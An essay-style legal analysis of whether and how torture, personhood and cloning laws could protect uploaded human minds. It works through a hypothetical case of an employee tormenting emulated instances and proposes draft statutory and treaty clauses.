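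Sponsors of the newer bills mostly talk about accountability. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Tennessee House Republican Caucus cites AI systems appointed as chief executives and entered as candidates for office in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Michele Reneau, the Tennessee bill's House sponsor, argues in *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons* that software cannot be jailed and that elected representatives should settle the matter before the courts do.

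The sponsors of these laws want humans held accountable, which is a sensible reason to keep a company from shifting its liability onto a chatbot. But it doesn't justify leaving an upload unprotected as a victim. A state could refuse to let software bear any legal responsibility and still punish people who hurt it. Prosecuting the employee for torturing Ana's instances, for example, would hold a human accountable.

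Religion also plays a part. According to The Regulatory Review, when Claggett was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings bear God's image. Liebman sees a similar belief behind Utah's law, but the evidence there is thinner. It is largely that the law's sponsor named the Bible as the book that best explains his politics. The doctrine does not obviously settle the case of an upload, since a believer who thought that the instance was Ana might conclude that it bore God's image too.

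### The critics

Liebman objects that the exclusion laws fit neither of the leading theories of personhood and deny personhood to nonhuman things while preserving it for corporations. The judges in the BINA48 hearings left such questions to legislatures, and he urges courts to stop doing so. Utah courts would find that advice hard to follow, because the state's statute forbids them to recognize an AI system as a person.

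Kalantry, in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, compares the Idaho and Utah laws with the protection of embryos and fetuses. Utah's homicide law expressly covers "an unborn child at any stage of its development". The comparison is useful to anyone drafting a law for uploads because Utah's legislators protected a victim of disputed status by naming it in the offence.

Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects mainly that the laws include no process for revising them. He proposes that they expire after ten years unless renewed, or that legislators review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI cognition has materially changed. Alexander and Caviola likewise call the bills premature and want states to keep their options open. A sponsor could answer that a legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, and Rost overstates their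 effect when he writes that they close the question permanently. His better argument is that laws can discourage inquiry without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96%.

Rost's review trigger would suit chatbots better than uploads. Researchers could emulate a human brain without learning anything new about whether language models are conscious, and that would not trigger the review. The first working emulation of a mammal's whole brain would be a better trigger for uploads, because it would give legislators some warning before anyone emulated a human brain.

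### Writing an exemption

A legislature could exempt uploads by ordinary statute. The simplest amendment would exclude emulations of human brains from the definition of "artificial intelligence". This would fail in Tennessee, because an upload would still be a software program, which is also on the state's list of things denied personhood. Exempting uploads from the whole list would raise the question of whether they were persons for every purpose, including owning property and making contracts. Legislators who had just voted 93 to 2 to deny personhood to software would probably refuse to do this.

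It would be easier to leave the definition of "person" alone and add uploads to the victims of particular crimes. Tennessee already does this for the unborn. In its homicide and assault laws, "another person" includes a human embryo or fetus when the phrase refers to the victim. A similar clause for uploads might read:

> When the word "another" in this part refers to the victim of an offense, it includes a running emulation of a human brain made from a scan of that brain, notwithstanding any law that excludes software from the meaning of "person". "Bodily injury" includes pain that the emulation experiences. This section does not make the emulation a person for any other purpose.

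The clause requires a scan, which excludes chatbots that merely imitate someone. It covers only running emulations, so stored files are left to the laws on data and copying. In a state that had adopted Ohio's bill, the clause would also have to override the declaration that AI systems are nonsentient. Otherwise, the defence would argue that the emulation could not experience pain. Congress could enact a similar clause for federal crimes, regardless of how states define a person.

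## The UN Convention against Torture applied to simulated minds

A clause in Tennessee's criminal code would probably not apply to a private server in another country, where the employee ran Ana's instances. But under the United Nations' *Convention Against Torture* (1984), more than 170 states have promised to make torture a crime. Article 1 defines torture as severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", that someone inflicts intentionally and for a purpose such as interrogation, punishment, intimidation or coercion, or for a discriminatory reason. A public official must inflict the pain, instigate it, or at least consent to it or acquiesce in it. The article excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

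According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Guide on anti-torture legislation* (2016), an act must have all four elements to meet the definition. The victim must also be "a person", a term the Convention does not define. Ana's instances suffered severely enough, but they may not be persons, and the employee had no connection with any state.

### Article 1 and the hour on the server

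Severe suffering is the easiest element to establish, because Ana's case assumes that the instances were conscious. Mental suffering counts equally with physical pain under the Convention, so a defence lawyer could not defeat this element just by arguing that software without a body cannot feel physical pain. The definition also sets no minimum duration for mental suffering, as *Prolonged Mental Harm* (2007) points out, so a court would not have to choose between one hour of clock time and 100 subjective hours.

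The severity of mistreatment depends partly on how long it lasts, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), a report by Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture. It also depends on the victim's age, health and vulnerability, and on whatever else the victim is going through at the time. UN rules ban solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. An upload running at 100 times normal speed would experience 15 days in 3.6 hours.

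The employee meant to hurt the instances, but might claim to have believed that software feels nothing. Melzer considers it enough that severe suffering was reasonably foreseeable in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could cite *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey in which most of the experts thought computer systems with subjective experience were possible in principle, with brain emulation as one route. But something can be possible in principle without being foreseeable in the ordinary course of events. Melzer also says that purely negligent conduct is not torture, which is hard to reconcile with a test of what the perpetrator should have known. A criminal court would probably want proof that the employee at least recognised the risk.

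Whether the employee's purpose falls under Article 1 depends on facts not given in the case. An employee who questioned each instance differently to get Ana's passwords would qualify, but one who only wanted to see what would happen might not. The purposes listed in Article 1 are examples, but any other purpose must have something in common with them. Melzer finds it hard to imagine a realistic case in which purposefully inflicting severe suffering on a powerless person would fall outside the definition. He was thinking mainly of prisoners and patients, though, and idle curiosity is a more likely motive when the victims are files on the perpetrator's own computer.

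The word "person" is a much bigger obstacle. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court reads a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of its object and purpose. That context includes the preamble to the Convention against Torture, which refers to "all members of the human family" and the "inherent dignity of the human person", suggesting that the drafters meant human beings. Ana's lawyer could reply that an instance with Ana's memories and character belongs to the human family in every way that matters to a ban on torture, and that nobody in 1984 was choosing between humans and uploads. This argument has some force, because nothing in Article 1 excludes uploads. But a state accused of violating the Convention would correctly respond that it had never agreed to protect them.

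The last element, official involvement, fails because no official knew about the server. The Committee against Torture, the ten experts who monitor the Convention, interprets this element broadly. Its 2008 general comment, reprinted in REDRESS's *The Law Against Torture*, holds a state responsible if its authorities have reasonable grounds to believe that private people are committing torture and do not exercise due diligence to stop and punish them. The Committee has applied this principle to rape, domestic violence, female genital mutilation and trafficking. If police in the country with the server had ignored a tip-off, their inaction might have counted as acquiescence in torture, but only if the victims are persons.

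The Committee has also treated rebel groups as officials where they exercised powers comparable to a government's. A lawyer might argue that a company hosting a whole community of uploads had comparable powers, because it would decide where they could go, whom they could talk to and whether they ran at all. The argument would be unlikely to succeed, since the Committee's decision on rebel groups concerned Somalia when the country had no central government.

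Existing law would still protect Ana herself in one situation. Melzer lists making someone witness the "real or purported" torture of others as a method of psychological torture. State interrogators who made Ana watch her instances appear to suffer until she talked could be guilty of torturing her, even if the instances were neither persons nor conscious, because the relevant suffering would be her own.

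### Suffering that the victim cannot remember

In Melzer's view, torture differs from other ill-treatment in that someone deliberately makes a powerless victim suffer in order to achieve something. He rejects the common assumption that torture is simply the most painful kind of ill-treatment.

Successive rapporteurs have treated powerlessness as a requirement for torture, although Article 1 does not mention it. Victims are powerless when they are under someone's physical or equivalent control and cannot resist or escape. Melzer's examples include a prisoner wearing a remote-controlled stun belt. An instance of an uploaded mind is even more powerless, because the operator controls its surroundings, its speed and whether it can speak, and can undo any resistance with a reset.

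In paragraphs 31 to 33 of the report, Melzer considers victims who do not feel or do not remember their suffering. He notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans medical experiments without consent in the same article as torture, although such experiments may not hurt. The Inter-American torture convention covers methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality, even if they cause no pain. Melzer adds that future drugs and neurotechnology might let a torturer break someone while suppressing the experience or the memory of it. He argues that excluding such cases for that reason alone would be incompatible with the purpose of the ban, and concludes that objectively inflicted mental harm can count as severe mental suffering even if the victim felt nothing.

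The employee's reset suppressed only the memory. Each instance felt everything during its 100 subjective hours, so a prosecutor would need only Melzer's more modest claim that forgetting suffering does not cancel it. That claim seems right, because a surgeon who knowingly operated on a conscious, paralysed patient and then gave a drug that erased the memory would still have caused agony.

The bolder claim, that harm can substitute for suffering, would matter if an operator painlessly edited an instance to make it obedient. This claim is weaker because Article 1 requires "pain or suffering", and a criminal court that convicted someone of causing suffering nobody felt would be changing the definition of the offence. A rapporteur's report may persuade courts but does not bind them, and the Committee has not settled the point.

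Near the end of the report, Melzer briefly describes "cybertorture". Computers can give an abuser anonymity, great power over the victim and almost complete impunity. The methods include threats, surveillance, public shaming, remote manipulation of stun belts and medical implants, and the "appropriation, deletion or manipulation of information". These acts on information hurt a human being indirectly, but if the information were an upload, they would amount to kidnapping, killing and assault. Melzer wants the interpretation of the torture ban to evolve with artificial intelligence, robotics and neurotechnology, but he discusses only new methods of torture and does not consider whether the victim could be software.

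In *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial in *Torture Journal*, Perez-Sales goes further in the same direction. Surveillance, exposure and constant uncertainty can do severe harm without contact or immediate pain, so Perez-Sales proposes that courts also consider cumulative damage to people's agency, identity, relationships and conditions of life. The core criteria are severity, persistence, intention and purpose. Further considerations are the imbalance of power, how hard the harm is to detect or attribute, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects a whole community.

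Ana's instances were completely in the employee's power, and the harm was almost undetectable. But a reset leaves no lasting damage to the instance's identity, so a court that relied mainly on the criterion of permanence might, oddly, treat the reset as a mitigating factor. Perez-Sales avoids this by letting acute suffering count on its own, and a law for uploads should do the same.

Perez-Sales also expects attribution will often be harder to establish than severity, since an operator, a vendor, a data broker and a platform may all have contributed. In Ana's case, one employee did everything. If that employee had rented the server from a cloud provider, a court would also have to ask what the provider knew.

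### Narrower and wider definitions

The offence in the U.S. Code's *Torture* chapter is narrower than the UN Convention's in several ways. The Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture (1985) is mostly wider than the UN Convention. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) defines torture as a crime against humanity.

| | UN Convention | US statute | Inter-American Convention | Rome Statute |
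|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Severe, physical or mental | Severe, but mental suffering requires "prolonged mental harm" | Physical or mental, or none if the method is meant to obliterate the personality or diminish capacities | Severe, physical or mental |
| Purpose | Interrogation, punishment, coercion, discrimination or something similar | None, but the torturer must specifically intend severe pain or suffering | Any | None |
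| Official | Required | Required | Required | Not required, but the act must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians |
| Victim | "A person" | "Another person" in the torturer's custody or physical control | "A person" | "A person" in the accused's custody or control |

The US statute applies only to torture committed outside the United States, so the foreign server would not prevent a prosecution. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court classified an instance's pain as physical or mental. If pain in a simulated body is physical, the prosecutor need not show that any harm lasted. If it is mental, because there is no real body, the prosecutor must prove "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four causes, such as a threat of imminent death or a procedure "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". The employee could then use the reset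 as a defence, even though it destroyed the evidence, by arguing that it had ended the harm within the hour.

The U.S. Department of Justice's 2004 opinion *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* withdrew the department's earlier view that severe physical pain must be comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. However, only Congress could remove the words "prolonged mental harm" from the statute. According to Melzer, the Committee against Torture has told the United States that this limit on mental suffering is too narrow.

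The Inter-American definition of torture would suit uploads better than the UN definition. It does not require severe pain, it covers acts done for any purpose, and its wording about obliterating the personality fits an operator who rewrites an instance's memories or character. But only states in the Americas can join the Inter-American convention, the United States has not joined, and the torturer must still be an official or someone acting at an official's instigation.

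The Rome Statute does not require an official to be involved, but it does require an attack that furthers the policy of a state or an organisation. The employee was acting alone and not furthering any such policy, though a thousand victims might count as widespread. A company that tormented every mind it hosted as a matter of policy would come closer to meeting the requirement.

Some countries punish torture by private people. Article 1 expressly leaves room for wider national laws, and the Association for the Prevention of Torture gives three examples. Uganda's act of 2012 covers anyone "acting in an official or private capacity". Brazil's law of 1997 covers private torturers and raises the penalty by a third for officials. Argentina's penal code also provides a penalty for private individuals. If the employee's server had been in Uganda, the absence of an official would not have mattered,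 and the main question would have been whether an instance was a "person".

A law that punished only officials for torturing uploads would miss most of the danger, because private companies, and people who steal from them, are likely to hold most scans. A reasonable argument for reserving the word "torture" for officials is that state torture is especially frightening, since the victim would ordinarily turn to the state for protection, while private cruelty is already a crime under the law of assault. The second half of this argument fails for uploads because the law of assault does not cover them.

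### Proving that software suffered

No server log can show that software feels anything, so a trial that depended on proving this would become a dispute between theories of consciousness, like the one Judge Natale's three experts would have had in the mock case of BINA48. A statute could avoid that dispute by defining suffering by function. The prosecutor would have to prove that the employee subjected an instance to conditions that would have caused Ana severe pain, and that the emulation reproduced the brain functions involved in feeling it. The defence could still argue that the emulation was crude, for example because it omitted pain pathways or hormones, but engineers and neuroscientists can usefully testify about that.

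A defender of integrated information theory would object that this punishes people for hurting something that cannot be hurt. The objection is serious, and the definition does assume that simulated minds can suffer. But wrongly excluding them would leave conscious people without protection from torture, whereas a ban would only stop sceptics from simulating someone's agony.

The remaining task is to show that the suffering was severe, which is more familiar. Courts do not measure human pain directly, and Melzer calls the difficulties of measuring it objectively insurmountable. *Prosecuting Sexual Violence as Torture* (2016) explains that under the US statute prosecutors can prove mental harm through witnesses, experts and medical evidence, and that juries may infer severe pain from all the circumstances. A jury could make the same inference from what the employee did to the instances.

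There would be few witnesses, because the instances remember nothing after the reset. An interviewee in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* suggests that copies would be obvious witnesses in a trial because they have privileged information about one another. Ana could testify about what her instances would have found unbearable, for example if the employee had used a phobia she had never told anyone about, but she could not say what happened on the server.

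The server's records might provide evidence of what the employee did to the instances. Ordinary logs could show how many instances the employee started, how fast they ran, what signals reached their simulated senses and when they were reset. If the software also saved the instances' neural activity, experts could compare it with recordings of Ana's living brain, which engineers would probably have made when they built the emulation. The most revealing evidence would be a snapshot that the software saved automatically partway through the hour, because it would contain the memories that the reset removed from the running instance.

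Using such a snapshot would be dangerous, because investigators would have to run a person who had just been tortured to take their testimony. An expert with the original scan and a complete record of the inputs might also be able to reproduce the hour exactly, but that would mean torturing another instance to prove that the first one had suffered. The law should forbid such reconstructions and limit experts to stored activity. Whether to run a snapshot is a harder question, because the person in it might want to testify and nobody can ask them without running it. A court could at least require comfortable surroundings and a guardian for any instance started from a snapshot.

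All of this evidence is easy to fake or destroy. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, sees promise in brain measurements as a record of abuse, but warns that neural signals are hard to interpret and that someone with access to a monitoring system could hide or falsify evidence. The employee had complete access to the server. Someone could also frame a host by editing an instance to remember torture that never happened. Perez-Sales concludes that the accounts of human victims of digital coercion are a necessary starting point but need independent corroboration. Electricity use or a cloud provider's bills might corroborate the accounts of Ana's instances, because running a thousand minds at 100 times normal speed would take an enormous amount of computing.

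If the logs were missing, a court might ask the operator to explain why. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights requires a state to give a plausible explanation when a person enters police custody healthy and leaves injured. That rule concerns the responsibility of states, and applying it to an individual defendant in a criminal trial could conflict with the presumption of innocence. Making it a separate offence to run an upload without keeping tamper-evident logs would be safer, because an operator who had destroyed the evidence of torture could still be convicted of that offence.

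*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the design of sentient digital minds, including the ability to express their interests freely and to say that they want to leave their current circumstances. A channel for such statements would let an instance complain before anyone could reset it. A thief would remove the channel, so it would be most useful against negligent or abusive hosts that operate openly.

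### Three ways to extend the Convention

Perez-Sales divides legal opinion on new technologies of coercion into three camps. One holds that existing human rights are enough if courts interpret them carefully. Another wants new rights that expressly protect the mind. The third thinks the law's idea of harm, built around separate acts by identifiable people, no longer fits these technologies. Someone who wants to protect uploads faces a similar choice between interpreting the Convention, adding to it and starting again.

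Reinterpreting the Convention would be quickest, because no state would have to ratify anything. The Committee could issue a general comment saying that "person" includes an upload, and national courts could follow it. An agreement among the parties on that reading would carry more weight, since courts must take such agreements into account under the Vienna Convention. But a new reading of "person" would not remove the requirement that a public official be involved. It would also be a poor basis for imprisoning anyone, because a defendant could fairly argue that the law gave no warning. And courts would soon have to decide whether "everyone" and "no one" include uploads in other human rights treaties, which also protect privacy, family life and the right to vote. Governments willing to ban the torture of uploads might refuse to grant them those rights.

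An additional protocol would be a separate agreement attached to the Convention, and would bind only the states that ratified it. The Optional Protocol of 2002, which created a system of visits to places of detention, is a precedent. It took effect in 2006 after 20 ratifications. Each state that ratified the new protocol would have to change its criminal law to match, but the protocol could extend the Convention's rules on jurisdiction and extradition to crimes against uploads. Amending the Convention itself would be harder. Under Article 29, an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, and it binds only the parties that have accepted it.

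A new treaty would give drafters the most freedom. They could drop the requirement that an official be involved, cover unauthorized copying and running as well as torture, and admit states that never joined the Convention. The treaty could also enter into force with few parties, as the Inter-American Convention allowed by requiring only two ratifications. The drawback is that any new crime it created would bind only the states that joined, whereas the existing ban on torture binds every state, including those that have ratified no treaty on the subject, as REDRESS explains.

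A protocol seems the best of the three, because it would give defendants clear warning and could deal with private torturers without reopening the Convention. Countries need not wait for one, since Article 1 already permits them to pass wider laws of their own. The central provisions might read:

> (1) Between the parties to this Protocol, "person" in Article 1 of the Convention includes a running emulation of a human brain made from a scan of that brain. (2) Each party shall also make it a crime for anyone to intentionally inflict severe pain or suffering on such an emulation, for any purpose and in any capacity. (3) An emulation experiences severe pain or suffering if its conditions would cause such pain or suffering in the person scanned and the emulation reproduces the brain functions involved. (4) It is no defence that the emulation does not remember the suffering, or that the accused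 believed emulations to be incapable of it. (5) Nothing in this Protocol limits the protection that the Convention gives to human beings.

The second paragraph would protect uploads from private torturers, which the Convention does not do for humans. Some governments would find this hard to defend in public, but humans already have that protection under the ordinary law of assault. Under the fourth paragraph, a sincere belief about consciousness would not be a defense for the employee, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the employee knew the file was an emulation of a person and intended the conditions that would have hurt that person.

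### Would this weaken the ban on torture?

The ban on torture is absolute, with no exception for war, public emergencies or orders from a superior. A critic could argue that an absolute rule survives only while people broadly agree on what it covers. If the ban included beings whose suffering was disputed, governments would ask for exceptions, perhaps for medical research on emulations, and might later use the same reasoning to justify exceptions for humans. The word "torture" might also lose some of its force. Perez-Sales, who favours a broad reading of the ban, complains that in the literature on digital coercion "conceptual inflation has often outpaced conceptual precision".

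Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that many human rights would make no sense for digital beings. This is plausible for the right to vote, because one person could start a thousand instances before an election. It is much less plausible for the right not to be tortured, because an upload of Ana that can suffer would have the same reasons as Ana to want the pain to stop.

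The proposed protocol is also less likely to dilute the Convention than it might seem, because it would add victims without lowering the threshold of suffering. The Committee against Torture has already applied the Convention to domestic violence and trafficking, which few people associated with torture in 1984, and still recognises no exceptions to the ban on torture. The greater danger is that governments invited to rewrite Article 1 would narrow it, which is a good reason to prefer a protocol to an amendment.

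The critic has a better case against extending the definition in two directions at once. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an emulation of a human brain that a company called OpenMind confines to its research centre and to virtual environments. Emma at first says she would prefer to leave, and security measures stop her from escaping when she tries. The paper argues that confining her wrongs her, as it would wrong an innocent human prisoner. That may well be true, but it does not make her confinement torture. If damage to agency or identity were enough for torture, as Melzer's bolder claim and some of the editorial's criteria might allow, any laboratory that kept an emulation against its will could be accused of torture, and so could a technician who altered one without its consent.

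A law for uploads should therefore keep the Convention's requirement that torture involve severe pain or suffering, and make unauthorized copying, confinement and alteration separate, lesser crimes. Those lesser crimes could have exceptions, such as for emergency repairs to a failing emulation, which an absolute ban on torture could not allow.

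## The bans on human cloning as a model for a ban on copying minds

Making it a crime to copy someone's mind without permission would be new, but governments have already banned one way of duplicating a human being, reproductive cloning, which creates a child with the same genes as someone else. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Less than a year later, European states opened a treaty against doing the same with humans. Nobody had cloned a human being by then, so the treaty shows that legislators can ban a use of technology before it is possible.

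A clone, though, is only a twin born later, with none of the original's memories, whereas a second instance of Ana would start with all her memories. Rules that suit clones may therefore be a poor fit for copied minds.

### The 1998 protocol

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) forbids any procedure "seeking to create" a person who has the same genes as someone else, "whether living or dead". Because of the word "seeking", a failed attempt also violates it. It supplements a convention on human rights and biomedicine, and only states that have joined that convention can join the protocol.

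Under Article 1, two people are genetically identical if they share "the same nuclear gene set". Without the word "nuclear", a cloner could have argued that a clone's genes did not match the original's. In the method that produced Dolly, technicians put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. The clone gets nearly all its genes from that nucleus, but a few come from the egg's mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) explains that the wording also allows for mutations that arise as a body develops, which make even identical twins differ slightly.

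The protocol has no exceptions. The parent convention lets states restrict some of its rights for reasons such as public safety, but Article 2 of the protocol rules this out for cloning. The drafters' main objection was that cloning uses a person as an instrument. They refused to make an exception even for a clone whom nobody would use in this way, because they thought everyone has an interest in a genetic make-up that no one else has chosen. However, a state can leave the protocol a little over three months after giving notice.

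The drafters let each state define "human being" for itself, which allowed more states to sign. European states disagreed about whether the term includes embryos, and the Netherlands declared on signing that it took the term to mean only people already born. The same compromise would undermine a treaty on uploads, because a state could join and then define its terms to exclude software, as Tennessee has done with "person".

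Nothing the employee did with Ana's scan would violate the protocol, no matter how a state defined a human being. The scan records how her neurons connect and fire, and an instance has no cell nuclei, so it can't share her nuclear gene set. The phrase "living or dead" would still be useful in a ban on copying minds, because Ana's directive takes effect only at her death, when she can no longer object herself.

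### Consent and sameness

The protocol bans human cloning even with consent, so a doctor who tried to clone Ana at her request would still violate it. The same rule for scans would criminalize every host that backed up a scan or moved it to a new server, because both involve copying the file. A law on copying minds would therefore have to depend on what the original had allowed.

The objection to using people as instruments applies even more strongly to uploads than to clones. Parents might love a cloned child for its own sake, but the employee started a thousand instances only to hurt them. Ana's consent should be necessary for making a copy, but it should not excuse cruelty to the copy. A flat ban like the protocol's would be right for starting an instance in order to make it suffer.

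Genes give courts a fairly clean test of sameness. A laboratory can compare two people's DNA decades after the event and get a clear answer. Minds are harder to compare. Suppose the employee had deleted Ana's childhood memories from the file, altered one synapse in a hundred, or kept only the regions involved in pain. A law that required an exact match would let anyone escape by changing a single bit. A threshold of 90% similarity would be arbitrary, and it isn't clear what a court would count, since a small change to some circuits might alter a personality more than a large change to others. (The genetic test may have a similar weakness. The protocol's allowance for natural mutations does not obviously extend to a cloner who edits a few genes on purpose.)

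It would be better to define a copy by where its data came from than by how closely it resembles the original mind. An edited version of Ana's scan would then be a copy, but a chatbot trained on her diary would not, however well it imitated her. The definition of the offence would still need to set a minimum amount of data, because otherwise even a single phone number recovered from her scanned memory would count as a copy.

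### The French crimes

The protocol sets no penalties. France has the most complete set of national cloning offences, which Parliament created in its 2004 bioethics law (*LOI n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004 relative à la bioéthique*, Journal officiel, 2004). The law put the main ones in a new part of the penal code on "crimes against the human species", next to crimes against humanity.

| French crime | Maximum penalty | Nearest counterpart for uploads |
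|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an intervention meant to produce a cloned child | 30 years and €7.5 million | Starting an instance without permission |
| Doing so as an organised group | Life and €7.5 million | Running stolen scans as a criminal business |
| Joining a group that has taken concrete steps to prepare it | Life and €7.5 million | Planning such a business |
| Letting someone take one's cells, eggs or sperm for cloning | 10 years and €150,000 | Agreeing to a scan that one knows is for unlawful use |
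| Inducing someone to do this by gifts, promises, threats or abuse of authority | 3 years and €45,000 | Pressing someone to accept such a scan |
| Advertising or propaganda for reproductive cloning | 3 years and €45,000 | Advertising stolen scans |

The Public Health Code still includes the main crime with the same penalty, according to the translation in French Business Law's *Research on the human embryo, human embryonic stem cells*.

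Under this scale, two people who buy equipment for a cloning that never happens could get life, while someone acting alone who clones a child could get at most 30 years. Legislators may have had cults in mind. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian movement, had announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. Weeks after the law passed, the deputy Georges Fenech asked the justice minister how it would apply to sects whose doctrine included cloning. A law for uploads should reverse this order, because one employee with a server can do more harm than a group that has only made plans.

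The two kinds of law would treat the original differently. In France, a person who gives cells for cloning commits a crime, because they help to bring about something the state forbids. Ana, in contrast, is a victim. Prosecuting the original would make sense only in an unusual case, such as when someone sold a scan knowing that the buyer meant to torment the instances.

The ban on propaganda would also be hard to adopt elsewhere. In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly protect someone who argued that copying minds without consent should be legal. But it would not protect an advertisement for stolen scans, so legislators could adopt the half of the provision that bans advertising.

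The French rules on acts abroad are more useful. Ordinarily, France can prosecute a citizen for a lesser offence committed abroad only if the act is also a crime there and a victim or the foreign government has complained. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, the minister told Fenech in October 2004 that neither condition applies to a French citizen who clones someone abroad. The 2004 law also removes both conditions for giving cells for cloning, whether the person is a French citizen or a foreigner who normally lives in France. Both conditions still apply when a French citizen advertises cloning abroad, but the minister thought France could prosecute over a website that people could read in France.

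Removing these conditions would matter even more for uploads. Many countries ban cloning, but none has a law against running a copied mind, so a requirement that the act be criminal in both countries would block every early prosecution. The victims would also rarely be able to complain. A rule of this kind would apply to the employee who ran Ana's instances only if the employee were a citizen or resident of the country that passed it.

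French prosecutors have 30 years to bring a cloning case. If the cloning has led to a birth, the period begins only when the child comes of age, which gives them until the clone is 48. The rule makes sense because children can hardly report the people who are raising them. An instance may be just as dependent at any age, because an operator can keep it from communicating for as long as the machine runs. An instance running at 100 times normal speed could live through 3,000 subjective years in 30 calendar years. For uploads, the period should begin when an instance is out of the offender's control and free to communicate. If no instance survives, a fixed period could run from the last time the offender ran the scan, much as the French period runs from the act itself if no child is born.

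French courts can confiscate the equipment used in cloning, such as microscopes and incubators. Applying the same penalty to crimes against uploads would be dangerous, because the equipment would include the server the upload runs on, and police who seized it in the usual way might switch off the victim.

### The treaty that failed

France and Germany took the issue of human cloning to the United Nations in 2001. On 12 December, the General Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, to prepare for treaty negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002). India's delegate later said that every state agreed on banning reproductive cloning. The states disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never put it into a womb.

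By late 2003, Costa Rica and its allies had proposed a treaty against all human cloning, while Belgium and its allies had proposed one that would ban reproductive cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other kinds. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Belgium supported the delay because it thought a vote on either proposal would be divisive. Uganda and Spain opposed it, arguing that the matter was urgent.

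The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but no treaty followed. Instead, the legal committee approved a declaration in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), it calls on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". This wording lets a government that permits research cloning argue that its rules are compatible with both. The full Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005).

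The states thus failed to ban something they agreed should be banned, because they tried to settle a more divisive question at the same time. A treaty against torturing uploads could fail in the same way if some governments also wanted it to ban all uploading or research on emulations. It would be safer to leave those subjects out of the treaty.

Supporters of a total ban on human cloning made the practical argument that once laboratories hold stocks of cloned embryos, it is hard to stop someone from implanting one. This argument is even stronger for scans. If anyone could lawfully hold a stolen scan and the only crime was running it, enforcement would depend on catching someone in the act, so holding a stolen scan should also be an offence.

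The New Atlantis' *Part Four* describes American bills that would have let researchers create cloned embryos but not transfer them to a womb. Critics called these "clone-and-kill" laws, and the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender objected that they would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". A scan that nobody is running can stay on a disk without harm, but the objection would be fair against a law that did nothing more than forbid running an unauthorized instance, because the operator would have to stop the instance to obey it. The law should at least let the operator keep the instance running while handing it over to the authorities.

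*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposed a treaty that would have avoided most of the dispute over research. The draft required states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy by cloning, and left open whether they should also suspend research cloning. Pregnancy is a good point to intervene because a cloner cannot skip it. It takes months and requires a willing woman and usually a clinic, which the draft also required states to oversee. Even so, Annas and colleagues thought monitoring and enforcement might be the hardest part. They wanted an internationally enforceable ban because scientists and laboratories can move between countries.

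Copying a scan has no such bottleneck. A 2.6-petabyte model of a human brain would take only about 58 hours to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The nearest equivalent to a pregnancy is the computing needed to run many instances fast. A government could license and inspect data centres able to run a thousand minds at 100 times normal speed, as it does fertility clinics. A single instance at normal speed would need far less hardware and be much easier to hide. Brain scanners would probably be rare at first and easier to control, but licensing them would not control scans that already existed.

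### Would a ban stigmatise the copies?

Kerry Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made the fullest case against the cloning bans in the book *Illegal Beings*. In *Summary of Part Two*, Macintosh (2005) compares the bans with the American laws that once forbade interracial marriage to prevent the birth of mixed-race children. Macintosh argues that in both cases the state practises "existential segregation", excluding an unpopular class of people by trying to keep them from existing. Some clones will be born anyway, because infertile couples will break the law, and those children will carry the stigma of a law meant to prevent their birth. Enforcing the law would also hurt them directly, because a state would have to turn some cloned children away at its borders to deter people from cloning abroad, and take parents from their children to punish lawbreakers. In another chapter,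 *The Costs of Anticloning Laws Outweigh Their Benefits*, Macintosh complains that lawmakers have virtually ignored these harms.

Macintosh concludes from this that the bans violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In a 2006 article, Macintosh added that they violate Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits discrimination, and that the UN should rescind its declaration. Macintosh's later book *Human Cloning* traces the bans to psychological essentialism, the intuition that each thing has a hidden essence that makes it what it is.

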